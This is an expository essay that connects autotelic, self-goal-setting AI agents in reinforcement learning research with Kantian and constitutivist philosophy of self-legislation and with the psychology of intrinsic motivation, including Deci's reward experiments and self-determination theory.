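# AI Agents That Generate Their Own Goals, and Whether They Govern Themselves

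## What it means for a machine to set its own goals

An autotelic agent is a learning system that generates and selects its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). In most machine learning, an engineer specifies a task and a way of scoring it, and the machine learns to score well. A machine trained like this tends to fail in situations the engineer did not foresee. Children at play make up their own problems and decide for themselves when they have solved them, and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to build machines that learn in the same way. Their work bears on the old philosophical question of what it takes for anything to govern itself.

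A small example illustrates most of the ideas. An agent sits in a room with a lever, five blocks and a screen showing random static. The agent has a camera and an arm with a gripper, and nobody has given it a task. It could pull the lever, line up the blocks, build a tower or watch the screen all day.

### Rewards and goals

The usual framework for such agents is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The room starts in some state $s$, which covers the positions of the arm, lever and blocks and the pattern on the screen. The agent takes an action $a$, such as closing the gripper, and the room changes to a new state $s'$. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to that step. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually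 count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 arriving ten steps late adds only about 0.35 to the total.

In this scheme the reward function alone defines the task. If an engineer gives one point for every pull of the lever, training will produce an agent that pulls the lever. The agent has no access to the function itself, so the learning algorithm can use only the rewards the agent receives for the steps it happens to take. Without a reward function, the agent can still act in the room, but nothing it does counts as better or worse. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, starts with an agent in this situation, which has no task. It describes the problem by its states, actions, starting conditions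 and the way one state leads to another, and leaves out the reward.

One step towards filling the gap is to replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each goal. The policy then takes two inputs, the current state and the current goal. With the same blocks in front of it, the agent reaches for a block under one goal and for the lever under another. This makes the agent more versatile, but the goals are still not its own, because in the standard version of the multi-goal problem engineers fix the set of goals in advance and the experimenter gives them to the agent along with the matching rewards.

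What exactly is a goal here? Colas and colleagues begin from a definition in psychology, by Elliot and Fryer (2008), on which a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. Their own version for machines is a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

The first member, $z_g$, is a compact representation of the goal, such as a list of numbers or an encoded sentence. The second, $R_g$, is a success test, a function that measures how far the agent has achieved the goal. Neither member corresponds to the psychologists' "committed". In the machine, the policy fills that role, choosing actions based on the current goal.

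"Stack two blocks" shows why a goal needs both parts. Suppose the blocks are 5 cm cubes. One way to represent the goal is as a set of target coordinates, with block A at a certain spot on the floor and block B 5 cm above it. The success test then measures the distance $D$ between where the blocks are and where they should be. It can pay a reward that grows steadily as the distance shrinks,

$$R_g(s) = -\alpha \, D(\varphi(s), z_g),$$

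where $\varphi(s)$ picks the block positions out of the full state and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Or it can pay 1 when the distance falls below some threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold matters a good deal. If block B stands on the floor right beside block A, it is about 7 cm from its target, so a threshold of 8 cm would count two blocks side by side as a stack. The representation would be the same as before, and yet the agent would be learning something else.

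The other way is to represent the goal as a sentence and test it with a yes-or-no classifier that checks whether one block rests on another. Any of the twenty ordered pairs of blocks would pass, anywhere in the room, whereas the coordinate test would fail a tower built a metre from the target. Whoever writes the success test therefore decides much of what the goal is, and an agent that picks "stack two blocks" from a list has left that decision to somebody else.

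### Which agents count as autotelic

Colas and colleagues use "autotelic" in both a demanding and a lenient sense. In the demanding sense, an autotelic agent learns to represent, generate, pursue and master its own goals. Besides learning to act, it must form representations of goals, work out which of these stand for valid goals, choose among them, and judge success. The lenient sense requires only that the agent choose its own goals, even if an engineer has supplied everything else. The lenient sense is more relevant here because most existing systems meet it and few meet the demanding one.

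The definition is easy to meet. The survey counts Never Give Up, a system that picks its goals uniformly at random, so choosing at random from an engineer's list is enough. Agent57 is a system for playing Atari video games. At the start of each round of play, a mechanism in Agent57 sets the balance between points scored in the game and a bonus that the system computes for itself. Its developers described this as a reward-shaping technique, separate from the agent, and did not speak of goals. Colas and colleagues observe that if one reads the balance as a goal and counts the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 "becomes autotelic", even though its program is unchanged. Whether a system sets its own goals therefore depends partly on where one draws the line around the system, so this definition cannot by itself settle whether the system governs itself.

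Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), a group that overlaps with the earlier one, give a later and stricter definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call an agent autotelic if its goal generation is "fully internal to the agent", and extrinsic if its goals come from outside. They call an agent teachable if other agents can influence how it generates goals. An agent that adopts tower-building as a goal after a person builds a tower in front of it is teachable to that extent. The definition of autotelic still presupposes a boundary between what is internal to the agent and what is not. Sigaud and colleagues add that generating goals does not make an agent open-ended, a term they reserve for processes that keep producing things an observer finds new. An agent could choose freely among the same six goals forever without being open-ended.

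An agent that doesn't choose its goals at random needs a standing preference for some goals over others. Researchers usually base this preference on ideas from the psychology of intrinsic motivation, which studies why people and animals explore and play without external rewards. Colas and colleagues divide artificial intrinsic motivations into two families.

Knowledge-based motives concern prediction. The agent compares what happens with what it expected and receives a reward for the mismatch, or for something related such as novelty or an improvement in its forecasts. For example, it might predict what will happen when it pulls a lever, then receive a reward for its surprise or for the drop in surprise from one pull to the next. Competence-based motives concern control. The agent sets itself a goal, such as holding the lever down or putting a red block on a blue one, and receives a reward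 for achieving it. A crude reward for surprise can keep an agent in front of a screen of static, which is endlessly surprising but contains nothing the agent can control.

An observer might not be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart, since both would be pulling the lever. But the agent with only a knowledge-based motive does not represent a goal. It pursues reward, which comes from its own forecasts. Colas and colleagues therefore reserve "autotelic" for the competence-based family. Under this usage, a curious machine does not necessarily set goals.

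### What the designer supplies

"Setting one's own goals" thus covers several things, which a designer can hand over to the agent one at a time. Five of them matter most.

| Part | The designer supplies it | The agent produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The goals | The designer gives the instruction "stack two blocks" | The agent picks what to attempt next |
| The goal space (all the goals the agent is able to represent) | The designer decides that goals concern the positions of the five blocks | The agent works out from experience what its goals can be about |
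| The success test | The designer writes the distance measure and the threshold | The agent learns to tell a stack from a near miss |
| The drive (the standing criterion for preferring some goals) | The designer decides that novel goals, say, come first | The agent alters what it prefers |
| The goal generator's own code | The designer writes the program that turns the drive into goals | The agent rewrites that program |

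The field has moved roughly down this list over time, though some proposals about the bottom rows are old. When Colas and colleagues surveyed the field, they classified 27 systems, all autotelic in the lenient sense. In 12 of them, engineers defined both the representation of goals and the success test. Another 9 learn at least part of the representation but use a success test that engineers wrote, and only 6 learn both. The systems also differ in how they pick goals. Some favour novel goals, some favour goals of middling difficulty, and others favour goals on which their performance is changing fastest. Researchers built in these preferences, and learning to apply one well does not mean that the system chose it.

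The table leaves out things the designer supplies in every case, such as the arm, the camera, the blocks in the room and the learning algorithm. Even an agent that rewrites its goal generator starts from a version somebody else wrote.

### Two senses of autonomy

People often call such agents autonomous, a word with two different meanings. In engineering, it means working without supervision. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a standard definition from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995): agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, and treats it as something a developer can adjust without changing the underlying model or its tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026)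 uses the word in the same sense when it reports that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, now works autonomously for longer. In philosophy, autonomy means giving oneself the law, a phrase that goes back to Kant. An autonomous being in this sense chooses its own goal or principle. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, points out that the engineering sense normally assumes a fixed goal. A self-driving car decides how to cross the city, but its designers have already set its purpose, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another.

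Autotelic agents fit neither sense neatly. They can lack autonomy in the engineer's sense altogether, since the agent in the room could still choose its own goals even if a technician had to approve every movement of the arm. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) also separate goal-setting from autonomy. They treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and assess the ability to form objectives as part of goal-directed behaviour.

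Some researchers who build autotelic agents start from the philosophers' concept of autonomy. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) begins with the word's Greek roots, defining autonomy as deciding by oneself (*autos*) on one's own rules (*nomos*). It then argues that an agent that did this without any constraint would be useless and perhaps dangerous, and proposes a weaker definition, in which autonomy is the ability to set one's own goals and learn to reach them from one's own learning signals. This is sensible engineering, but it replaces rules with goals, and how much of the original concept remains is an open question.

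The question is whether an agent that sets its own goals in the engineering sense comes close to giving itself the law. Because somebody designed the drive that generates its goals, it may instead remain under heteronomy, which is government by a law whose authority comes from elsewhere.

Totschnig holds that a machine could in principle be autonomous in the full philosophical sense. In his view, an artificial intelligence that developed a general understanding of the world and of itself might change even its final goal, the one it pursues as an end in itself. He does not claim that anyone can build such a machine today. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) takes a more modest position. It grants that every autonomous system starts from goals given to it in advance, and holds that agency lies in the ability to develop new goals while pursuing those.

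The opposite answer is that machines cannot set their own goals because of how they are made. In *Normgiving Technology?*, Gransche argues that machines cannot escape heteronomy, or rule from outside, because their designers' specifications determine them, and that talk of autonomous machines is a metaphor. He allows that people may take their laws from tradition, so long as they acknowledge them as binding and are able to reject them. He finds this missing in a car that can choose its route to Munich but cannot decline to go. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside" and that this will not change. Gransche, by contrast, sets aside as speculative the question of whether machines might one day develop an equivalent of human reason or will.

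## Self-legislation in Kant and the constitutivists, 1785 to 2015

Gransche calls machines heteronomous, using Kant's term, which Kant also applied to much of ordinary human life. A woman who works only because she wants money, fame or even other people's happiness acts on a heteronomous principle in Kant's sense, even though nobody has told her what to want. This follows from his account of what it is to act on a law.

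### Kant on laws and principles

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws. A dropped stone falls as the law of gravity describes, without any idea of the law. Only rational beings can act "according to the conception of laws", meaning they can think of a principle and act because of it. Kant calls this ability the will. A perfectly rational being would always do what its principles require. Human beings also have impulses that can conflict with their principles, so they experience these principles as commands, or imperatives.

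A hypothetical imperative tells a person what to do if she wants something. If she wants to pass the exam, she must study, but the command no longer applies if she stops wanting to pass. A categorical imperative binds her whatever she wants. Since it cannot rest on any particular purpose, Kant thinks it can require only that the principle a person acts on (her maxim) be one she could will as a law for everyone. His best-known example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises or lend money, and the man's own plan would fail. He needs other people to promise honestly while he makes an exception for himself.

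Kant distinguishes autonomy from heteronomy by where a principle gets its force. If a man tells the truth to protect his reputation, the principle binds him only because he wants to keep that reputation, and his will is heteronomous. Kant finds heteronomy in every moral theory based on happiness, moral feeling, an ideal of perfection or God's commands, since each makes the law depend on an object that a person must first take an interest in. An autonomous will acts on a principle because the principle is fit to be a law, and needs no further incentive.

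People who give themselves the moral law cannot choose its content. The borrower cannot legislate that he may make false promises, however sincerely he tries, because his own reason prohibits them, as anyone's would. This is puzzling because lawmakers can usually repeal their laws. Richard McCarty's *About the Groundwork* answers on Kant's behalf that people commit themselves to the moral law outside time, where there is no later moment at which to repeal it. Later philosophers in this tradition mostly try to avoid such a demanding metaphysical claim.

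McCarty also points out that Kant applied "autonomous" and "heteronomous" to wills and principles, never to actions. Two shopkeepers may both give a child the right change, one because it is honest and the other because cheating is bad for business. Kant insists, from the preface of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* on, that moral goodness requires acting for the sake of the moral law as well as conforming to it. Both shopkeepers conform to it, but an observer could not tell from their actions which one acted for its sake.

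Kant argues from freedom that a will can work like this. In the last chapter of the *Groundwork*, he describes the will as a kind of causality that rational beings exert, which is free if it can act without outside causes determining it. Causes work by laws, so even a free will must have a law. If something outside the will supplied that law, the will would not be free, so it must supply its own.

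### Choosing every end and still serving inclination

Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) describes a more modest capacity, the ability to set ends. An end is something a person chooses to bring about, where the thought of it moves her to act. Kant argues that other people can force her to do things that serve their ends, but they cannot force her to have an end, because only she can adopt one for herself. He takes the ability to set ends of any kind to be what distinguishes humanity from animality.

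In Kant's sense, a person can set her own ends without giving herself the law. Suppose a woman inherits enough money never to work again. She takes up the cello, gives it up for sailing, learns Portuguese and founds a small museum. Nobody assigned her these projects. She thinks carefully about each one and always chooses what she expects to enjoy most. She sets all her own ends, but she does so on the principle of doing whatever pleases her most, and her inclinations determine what that principle requires. If she would enjoy keeping a borrowed boat more than returning it, and the owner has forgotten about it, she will keep it. She could come to live by a law of her own and still sail every weekend, but she would have to return the boat because it is not hers.

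Kant imagines a being much like this one in his book on religion (1793). It is the most rational being in the world and reasons expertly about how to satisfy its inclinations, but Kant says it might never suspect that a moral law exists.

Kant also denies that an action is free just because its causes lie inside the agent. Leibniz had described a spiritual automaton, moved by ideas rather than matter. In *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant replies that if human freedom amounted to this, it would be no better than "the freedom of a turnspit", a mechanical device for roasting meat, "which, when once it is wound up, accomplishes its motions of itself". The turnspit runs without anyone cranking it, but whoever built it and wound it up has already determined what it will do.

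Kant therefore demands transcendental freedom, the power to begin an action without earlier events determining it. He does not claim that anyone can observe this power, but in the preface to the same work he argues that people must have it because pure reason can move them to act. He later gives an example. A prince threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not dare to predict that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. This is a weak proof, since a man can be wrong about what he is able to do. The standard is also severe, because every human being fails it unless Kant is right that people have a side to them outside the chain of causes. One can reject that metaphysics and still accept the smaller point that having an inner source for one's movements is not enough for governing oneself.

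### Korsgaard on reflection and action

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, has done the most to rebuild Kant's account on premises that more people can accept. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the fact that human beings can step back from their own desires. Unlike a hungry animal, which goes after food, a hungry person can notice her hunger and ask whether it is a good reason to eat now. Korsgaard argues, in a passage that Thomas Nagel quotes in his reply, *Universality and the Reflective Self*, that anyone who can observe her own mind can also stand back from it and question it. Once she has done this, the strength of a desire no longer settles whether to act on it. She needs a reason, and therefore some principle for telling which desires to act on.

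Korsgaard thinks that people find such principles in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. A nurse who wants to go home may find that she cannot walk out on a patient who has nobody else and still be the nurse she takes herself to be. A nurse could give up nursing, and that obligation with it. But Korsgaard argues that nobody can give up every identity and continue to act, because a person with no conception of who she is would have no reasons, and a reflective being cannot act without reasons. The need for an identity comes from being human, so a person's humanity is the source of her reasons, and she must value it to act at all.

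To extend the argument to other people's humanity, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat her own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore everyone else's. This step is the hardest to accept, and she carefully separates it from the rest of the argument. In her view, a will needs some law, but laws can differ in scope. Someone who treats each passing desire as a reason has a law that covers only the moment. The heiress has a law that covers the interests of her own life, which makes her an egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law.

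The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated the gap with a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself for breaking it. Korsgaard granted that the Mafioso is under a real obligation to his code, though she thinks enough reflection would lead him to give it up. Nagel objects that she has the order of explanation backwards. In his view, a man who dies rather than betray his friends to killers does so because of what would happen to the friends, and his picture of himself depends on his caring about them.

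*Self-Constitution* (Korsgaard 2009) bases its argument less on identity and more on action itself. If a craving carries a man's hand to the bottle while he looks on, the craving has moved the hand and he has done nothing. For a movement to be his action, it must come from him as a whole. He makes himself into such a whole, or constitutes himself, by acting on principles that meet both of Kant's imperatives. The hypothetical imperative requires him to take the means to his ends, and unless he does, he brings nothing about. The categorical imperative requires his principle to cover more than the present case. Otherwise there is no difference between him and whichever impulse is strongest, so nobody is there to choose. The imperatives are therefore standards that a movement must meet to count as an action, just as a building must keep out the weather to count as a house.

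Constitutivism is the view that the norms binding an agent follow from what it is to be an agent. It has an obvious difficulty explaining wrongdoing. If something must meet the standards to count as an action, bad action seems impossible, and a person who did wrong would not have acted at all. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* lists explaining irrational and immoral action among the three tasks of Korsgaard's argument, and finds the notion of an agent's unity problematic throughout. Korsgaard answers that the standards can be met to different degrees. In a later note, she writes that an object fits under a concept "only to the extent that it conforms" to its standards. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a poor one. Similarly, a person who acts on a bad principle still acts, but unifies himself poorly as an agent.

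### Velleman on making sense

J. David Velleman, another American philosopher, uses the same strategy but assumes much less about what agency involves. He describes a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he has no idea what he is doing there. Nothing blocks his way, but he stops because he does not want to go on doing something he cannot understand. Velleman concludes that agents have a standing aim of making sense to themselves. In his replies to critics in the *Symposium on How We Get Along*, he explains that an agent aims "to do things only if they make sense", but must also have some other motive for doing them. Hunger, for example, gives the man a motive to eat, and the aim of making sense helps determine whether he eats during a funeral or with his hands.

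Norms follow from the aim of acting intelligibly, because any aim sets a standard of success. Considerations that make an action intelligible count towards success, so they are reasons for the action. Every agent has this aim, whatever else he wants, so the standard applies to every agent. Tamar Schapiro agrees with much of this and adds, in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency* (2014), that people must continually work to realise their agency by guiding themselves according to its aim.

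The standard is the same for everyone, but the actions that meet it differ from person to person. A man who has cheated his partners for thirty years might surprise himself by suddenly turning honest, so another swindle might make more sense to him. Velleman accepts much of this variation. He allows that some people understand themselves through stories and others through psychological explanations, and that being an agent doesn't require either one. His norm is very hard to escape, but it is much weaker than Kant's prohibition on false promises.

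### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch attacked both theories in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He grants that agency has a constitutive aim and does not dispute what it is. He imagines a shmagent, a being that is very similar to an agent but lacks this aim. If told that it therefore does not count as an agent, the shmagent can answer "So what?" In "Shmagency Revisited" (2011), Enoch compares it to someone who moves chess pieces because he likes how they look. If someone objects that kings do not move like that and that he is not really playing chess, he can dismiss the objection because he never wanted to play.

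If constitutivists reply that there is a good reason to be an agent, that reason would have to come from somewhere other than the nature of agency, and agency would no longer be the source of all norms. Without such a reason, they have shown only that if someone has reason to be an agent, she has reason to follow the standards of agency. Even taking part in an activity does not supply the missing reason. A chess player's best move may be to advance her rook, but if the building is about to collapse, she should run instead.

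The usual reply is that nobody can quit agency as one can quit chess. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) gives two grounds for this. First, agency includes every other enterprise, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to resume are all things that agents do. Second, agency is closed under reflection, meaning that a person who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is exercising her agency in asking. A shmagent that challenged the constitutivist would therefore already be giving and asking for reasons, since merely making the right sounds would not amount to a challenge.

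Enoch had anticipated something like this, and suggested that a shmagent might take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims. A prisoner forced to play chess at gunpoint can make the moves without caring about winning. Ferrero answers that such a prisoner is pretending to play chess, and that pretending is a full intentional action, so nobody could pretend to be an agent without being one.

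In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) quotes Velleman's reply that the question conflates two situations. In his view, someone choosing between agency and shmagency is already an agent. Otherwise, she is making an "autonomish shmoice" between "alternatoids", and nobody knows what that would be.

Silverstein thinks that talk of inescapability was a mistake, since people escape agency every night when they fall asleep. A person can leave agency on purpose only by performing one last action, but that does not make agency inescapable, just as her office is not inescapable because she must do something in it before she can leave. He therefore distinguishes an agent who asks whether to remain one from a being outside agency. The agent, who may be deciding whether to throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades, asks a good question, and agency's own norm answers it. The norm has no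 less authority if it requires her to give up her agency. For a being outside agency, the question does not arise, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. Inventing the word "shmaction" does not create reasons for shmaction, any more than calling the behaviour of rocks "raction" would give rocks reasons.

These replies defeat the challenge in its original form, because only an agent can demand a reason to be an agent. The replies do less to show that agents should obey the standards of agency. Ferrero accepts that constitutivism disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him, and that nothing guarantees that agents have reason to be agents. Silverstein goes further and claims that to be a reason simply is to be suitably related to the constitutive aim. His argument needs the premise that only beings capable of reasoning can have reasons. Someone who thinks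 that a squirrel has a reason to run from a hawk will reject that premise, and Silverstein acknowledges that philosophers of action dispute it.

Both defences are also very general. Ferrero leaves aside whether anyone can derive substantive norms from agency, and Silverstein treats Kieran Setiya's charge that the constitutive aim is too slim to yield them as a separate objection. Ferrero even allows that a shmagent may only be proposing a different conception of agency, in which constituting oneself is optional. This leaves Korsgaard more exposed than Velleman. The more she builds into agency, the easier it is to imagine someone who lacks some of it but still asks for reasons and acts on them. It is harder to imagine someone doing this without Velleman's constitutive aim, but that aim settles much less about how to behave.

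None of these philosophers thinks an agent picks its most basic standard. Kant's lawgiver cannot repeal the moral law, and nobody chooses to want to make sense. A standard an agent never chose can still be its own law if the standard's authority comes from the agent's own reasoning or from what it is to be an agent.

### Five conditions

Their accounts yield five conditions for self-legislation, though the authors do not all require the same ones.

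1. The agent sets ends. Kant requires this, and so does Korsgaard, for whom choosing an action includes choosing what to do it for. Velleman lets the agent's existing motives supply the ends and asks only that the agent regulate which of them it acts on.

2. The agent represents the principle it acts on. This is Kant's difference between a rational being and a falling stone, and Korsgaard keeps it. Velleman asks for something looser, an agent's understanding of who it is and what it is doing.

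3. The agent can withhold action from a drive and ask for a reason. All three require this in some form. Korsgaard makes it the starting point of her theory, and Ferrero and Silverstein both treat acting on reasons as part of agency itself. Kant alone adds that no earlier event may determine the outcome.

4. The agent can count its own act as a breach. Kant's imperatives address only beings that can fail to follow them. Korsgaard needs the condition to make room for bad actions, and for Velleman an agent that does something senseless has fallen short of its own aim.

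5. The agent takes its principle to bind anyone in the same position, whatever that person happens to want. Kant requires this without exception. Korsgaard requires it for the moral law but grants the Mafioso real obligations without it, and Velleman does not require it. The heiress may well satisfy the other four, since she can know her principle, resist a whim for the sake of a greater pleasure and reproach herself for a dull choice. She fails here, because her reason for keeping the boat has no force for anyone who would not enjoy it.

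## Intrinsic motivation in psychology, 1950 to 2000

Kant, Korsgaard and Velleman ask how people should govern the desires they already have. Psychologists study where those desires come from, and in the 1940s most experimental psychologists held that everything an animal or a person does serves a bodily need or earns an external reward. In Clark Hull's theory, a lack of food, water or sex, or the presence of pain, creates an uncomfortable bodily state called a drive, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever reduces it. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner left out the inner state and studied only rewards and punishments. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) point out in *Beyond Reinforcement* that the behaviourists had good grounds for confidence, because decades of experiments had shown that well-placed rewards could shape and sustain what animals did.

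According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), Robert Woodworth, not Hull, coined the term "drive". He took it from mechanics, where it means the supply of energy that sets a machine going. Hull used the word only for bodily needs, whereas the engineers who build autotelic agents use it more broadly. Woodworth thought people also act for the "pleasure of being a cause", an idea psychologists took up again forty years later.

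### Puzzles without pay

Play and exploration were hard to explain with Hull's theory. Rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a maze full of unfamiliar objects. In 1950, Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys learned to open it, though they got nothing for doing so. In another experiment, two monkeys that were neither hungry nor thirsty kept taking apart a harder puzzle for ten hours. Food could even disrupt this kind of activity. A behaviourist could reply that some unnoticed earlier reward must have taught the monkeys to handle things. Ryan and colleagues reject this reply as unscientific, and it is hard to test.

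Harlow proposed a separate drive to manipulate objects, and others proposed a drive to explore. Robert White argued in "Motivation Reconsidered" (1959) that these additions stretched the word "drive" too far. Hunger comes from a lack, and an animal eats to end the discomfort. A monkey working on a puzzle isn't making up for a lack, and it seeks stimulation rather than relief. White proposed instead that animals and people have a motive to affect their surroundings, which he called effectance. Satisfying it produces a feeling of efficacy, and interest fades once a situation offers nothing new to do. The motive is useful because it builds competence, White's word for the ability to deal effectively with the world. Human infants can do very little at birth, and they would learn mostly about food if they explored only when hungry.

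Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity from about 1950, stayed closer to Hull's theory. He thought that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity create uncertainty or conflict, and that people look for information to reduce it. All four depend on a comparison, since a thing is new or surprising only relative to what someone already knows. Berlyne also distinguished curiosity about a particular question from the curiosity of a bored person who wants any change at all. Curiosity as he described it is an early version of the knowledge-based motives that engineers later turned into computed rewards, while White's effectance resembles the competence-based ones.

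### What happens when somebody pays

Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, asked how a reward affects someone who already enjoys an activity. Most theories of the time implied that people would do more of the activity while they were paid and return to their earlier level when the pay stopped. Deci expected them to end up below that level. He drew on Richard de Charms's 1968 argument that people like to feel they are the origin of what they do and dislike feeling like a pawn. People who are paid to solve puzzles may start to see the money as the reason they do it.

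Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, tested this on 24 students with the Soma puzzle, a set of three-dimensional pieces that fit together into many different figures. Each student came to three sessions on separate days and tried to build figures shown in drawings. In the first session, nobody mentioned money. Halfway through, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and told the student to do anything they liked. The room contained magazines and more puzzles, and a hidden observer timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles. In the second session, one group could earn a dollar for each of four puzzles, and the other group worked as before. In the third, the experimenter told the first group that there was no money left to pay them, and then left the room again.

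The students who had earned money spent much less of their free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first. Lavorata, in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, gives the combined difference for the two groups as 77.6 seconds, about a sixth of the eight minutes. The evidence is weak, because the difference was only marginally significant and could easily have arisen by chance among 24 people. Deci's second experiment had eight participants, the headline writers at a student newspaper. One team of four received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, its members barely got faster, while the unpaid team continued to improve. In the third experiment, Deci replaced the dollar with praise, and interest held up better than in the control group. Richard Ryan, who later developed Deci's theory with him, concedes with his co-authors that a journal would very probably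 reject the paper today.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a stronger test in 1973. They watched children at a nursery school and selected those who most liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others drew without knowing about the certificate and received it as a surprise, and a third group drew and received nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom again and let the children play with whatever they wanted. Those who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, against 17 per cent for children with no certificate and 18 per cent for those who got it as a surprise. The two rewarded groups received the same certificate but differed in whether the children had drawn in order to get it, so the prize itself cannot explain the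 drop.

### The dispute over rewards

By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, and psychologists disagreed about what they showed. In *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined 96 of them and concluded that reward does not reduce intrinsic motivation overall and that praise increases it. The only harm they found came from tangible rewards that people expect to get simply for doing a task, and they called this effect minimal. When critics objected, they replied that the effect was also easy to avoid.

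In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. They measured effects by *d*, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If free-choice times follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 means the average rewarded person later spends less time on the task than about two-thirds of unrewarded people. The table combines their figures with those from their later summary, *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001).

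| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice time | Effect on self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Expected, for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Expected, for doing it well | −0.28 | not significant |
| Unexpected | not significant | not significant |
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The two sides agree that praise helps and that promising a prize merely for doing something does some harm. They disagree about how large the harm is and how many kinds of reward cause it, largely because they counted different results. According to Deci and colleagues, Cameron and Pierce mixed boring tasks with interesting ones and included measurements from periods when the reward was still on offer. In eleven experiments that used both kinds of task, rewards reduced free-choice time on the interesting tasks (*d* = −0.68) but had no significant effect on the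 boring ones, presumably because there was little interest to lose. The largest effect in the analysis by Deci and colleagues (*d* = −0.88) came from six studies in which pay depended on performance and some participants got less than the maximum, as commonly happens at work.

On these points the 1999 analysis is the better guide, though the researchers were testing their own theory. *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* describes the effect of rewards for good performance as still disputed, with reviews on both sides. Across all tangible rewards, the effect on behaviour (−0.34) is also about five times the effect on what people report (−0.07). People who have worked for a prize go back to the activity less, but report liking it only slightly less. Nearly all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic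 Motivation?* notes. In one exception, a 2008 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, toddlers of about 20 months readily picked up things an adult had dropped, but those who received a toy for helping later helped less often than those who received praise or no response.

### Self-determination theory

Deci explained his results by arguing that a reward can both control people, so that they no longer feel they are acting by choice, and inform them that they are good at something. Paying a dollar per puzzle is mostly controlling, while praise is mostly informative. If this is right, praise should reduce intrinsic motivation when the person giving it is clearly using it to steer someone. Across five experiments that compared the two kinds of praise, Deci and colleagues report that informative praise raised free-choice time (*d* = 0.66) and controlling praise lowered it (*d* = −0.44).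 This supports the explanation better than the effect of money does, because it separates control from payment.

Deci and Ryan built these ideas into self-determination theory, which holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Competence is the need to be effective and to develop one's abilities, which White had described under another name. Relatedness is the need to care for other people and be cared for by them. Autonomy is the need to experience oneself as the source of one's actions, or to act in line with one's own values. According to the theory, people who cannot meet these needs suffer, much as they would without food. Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that psychologists were wrong to study goals without also studying needs, because needs make some goals matter to people.

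Most of what adults do is not play, and the theory also covers actions that people perform for the sake of something else. It places their reasons on a scale. If a teenager visits her grandfather every Sunday because her parents will otherwise stop her allowance, her motivation is external. If nobody would punish her but she would feel guilty for staying at home, it is introjected: she has taken over the pressure without accepting the reason for it. Her motivation is identified if she thinks it important that he should not be alone, and integrated if this conviction also fits with the rest of what she cares about, so that visiting him is part of being the kind of person she wants to be. Even then it is extrinsic, because she goes for his sake and would go even if she expected to be bored. It would be intrinsic if she went because she enjoyed playing cards with him.

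Deci and Ryan count external and introjected motivation as controlled, and identified and integrated motivation as autonomous. The teenager may well have learned from her parents that one looks after old relatives. That doesn't make her less autonomous, provided she now endorses the value and no longer feels it as pressure. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with inventing one's values or managing without other people, and the theory even holds that children need close relationships to make a value their own. (Lev Vygotsky had made a similar claim about thinking, which he believed children develop out of conversations with others.)

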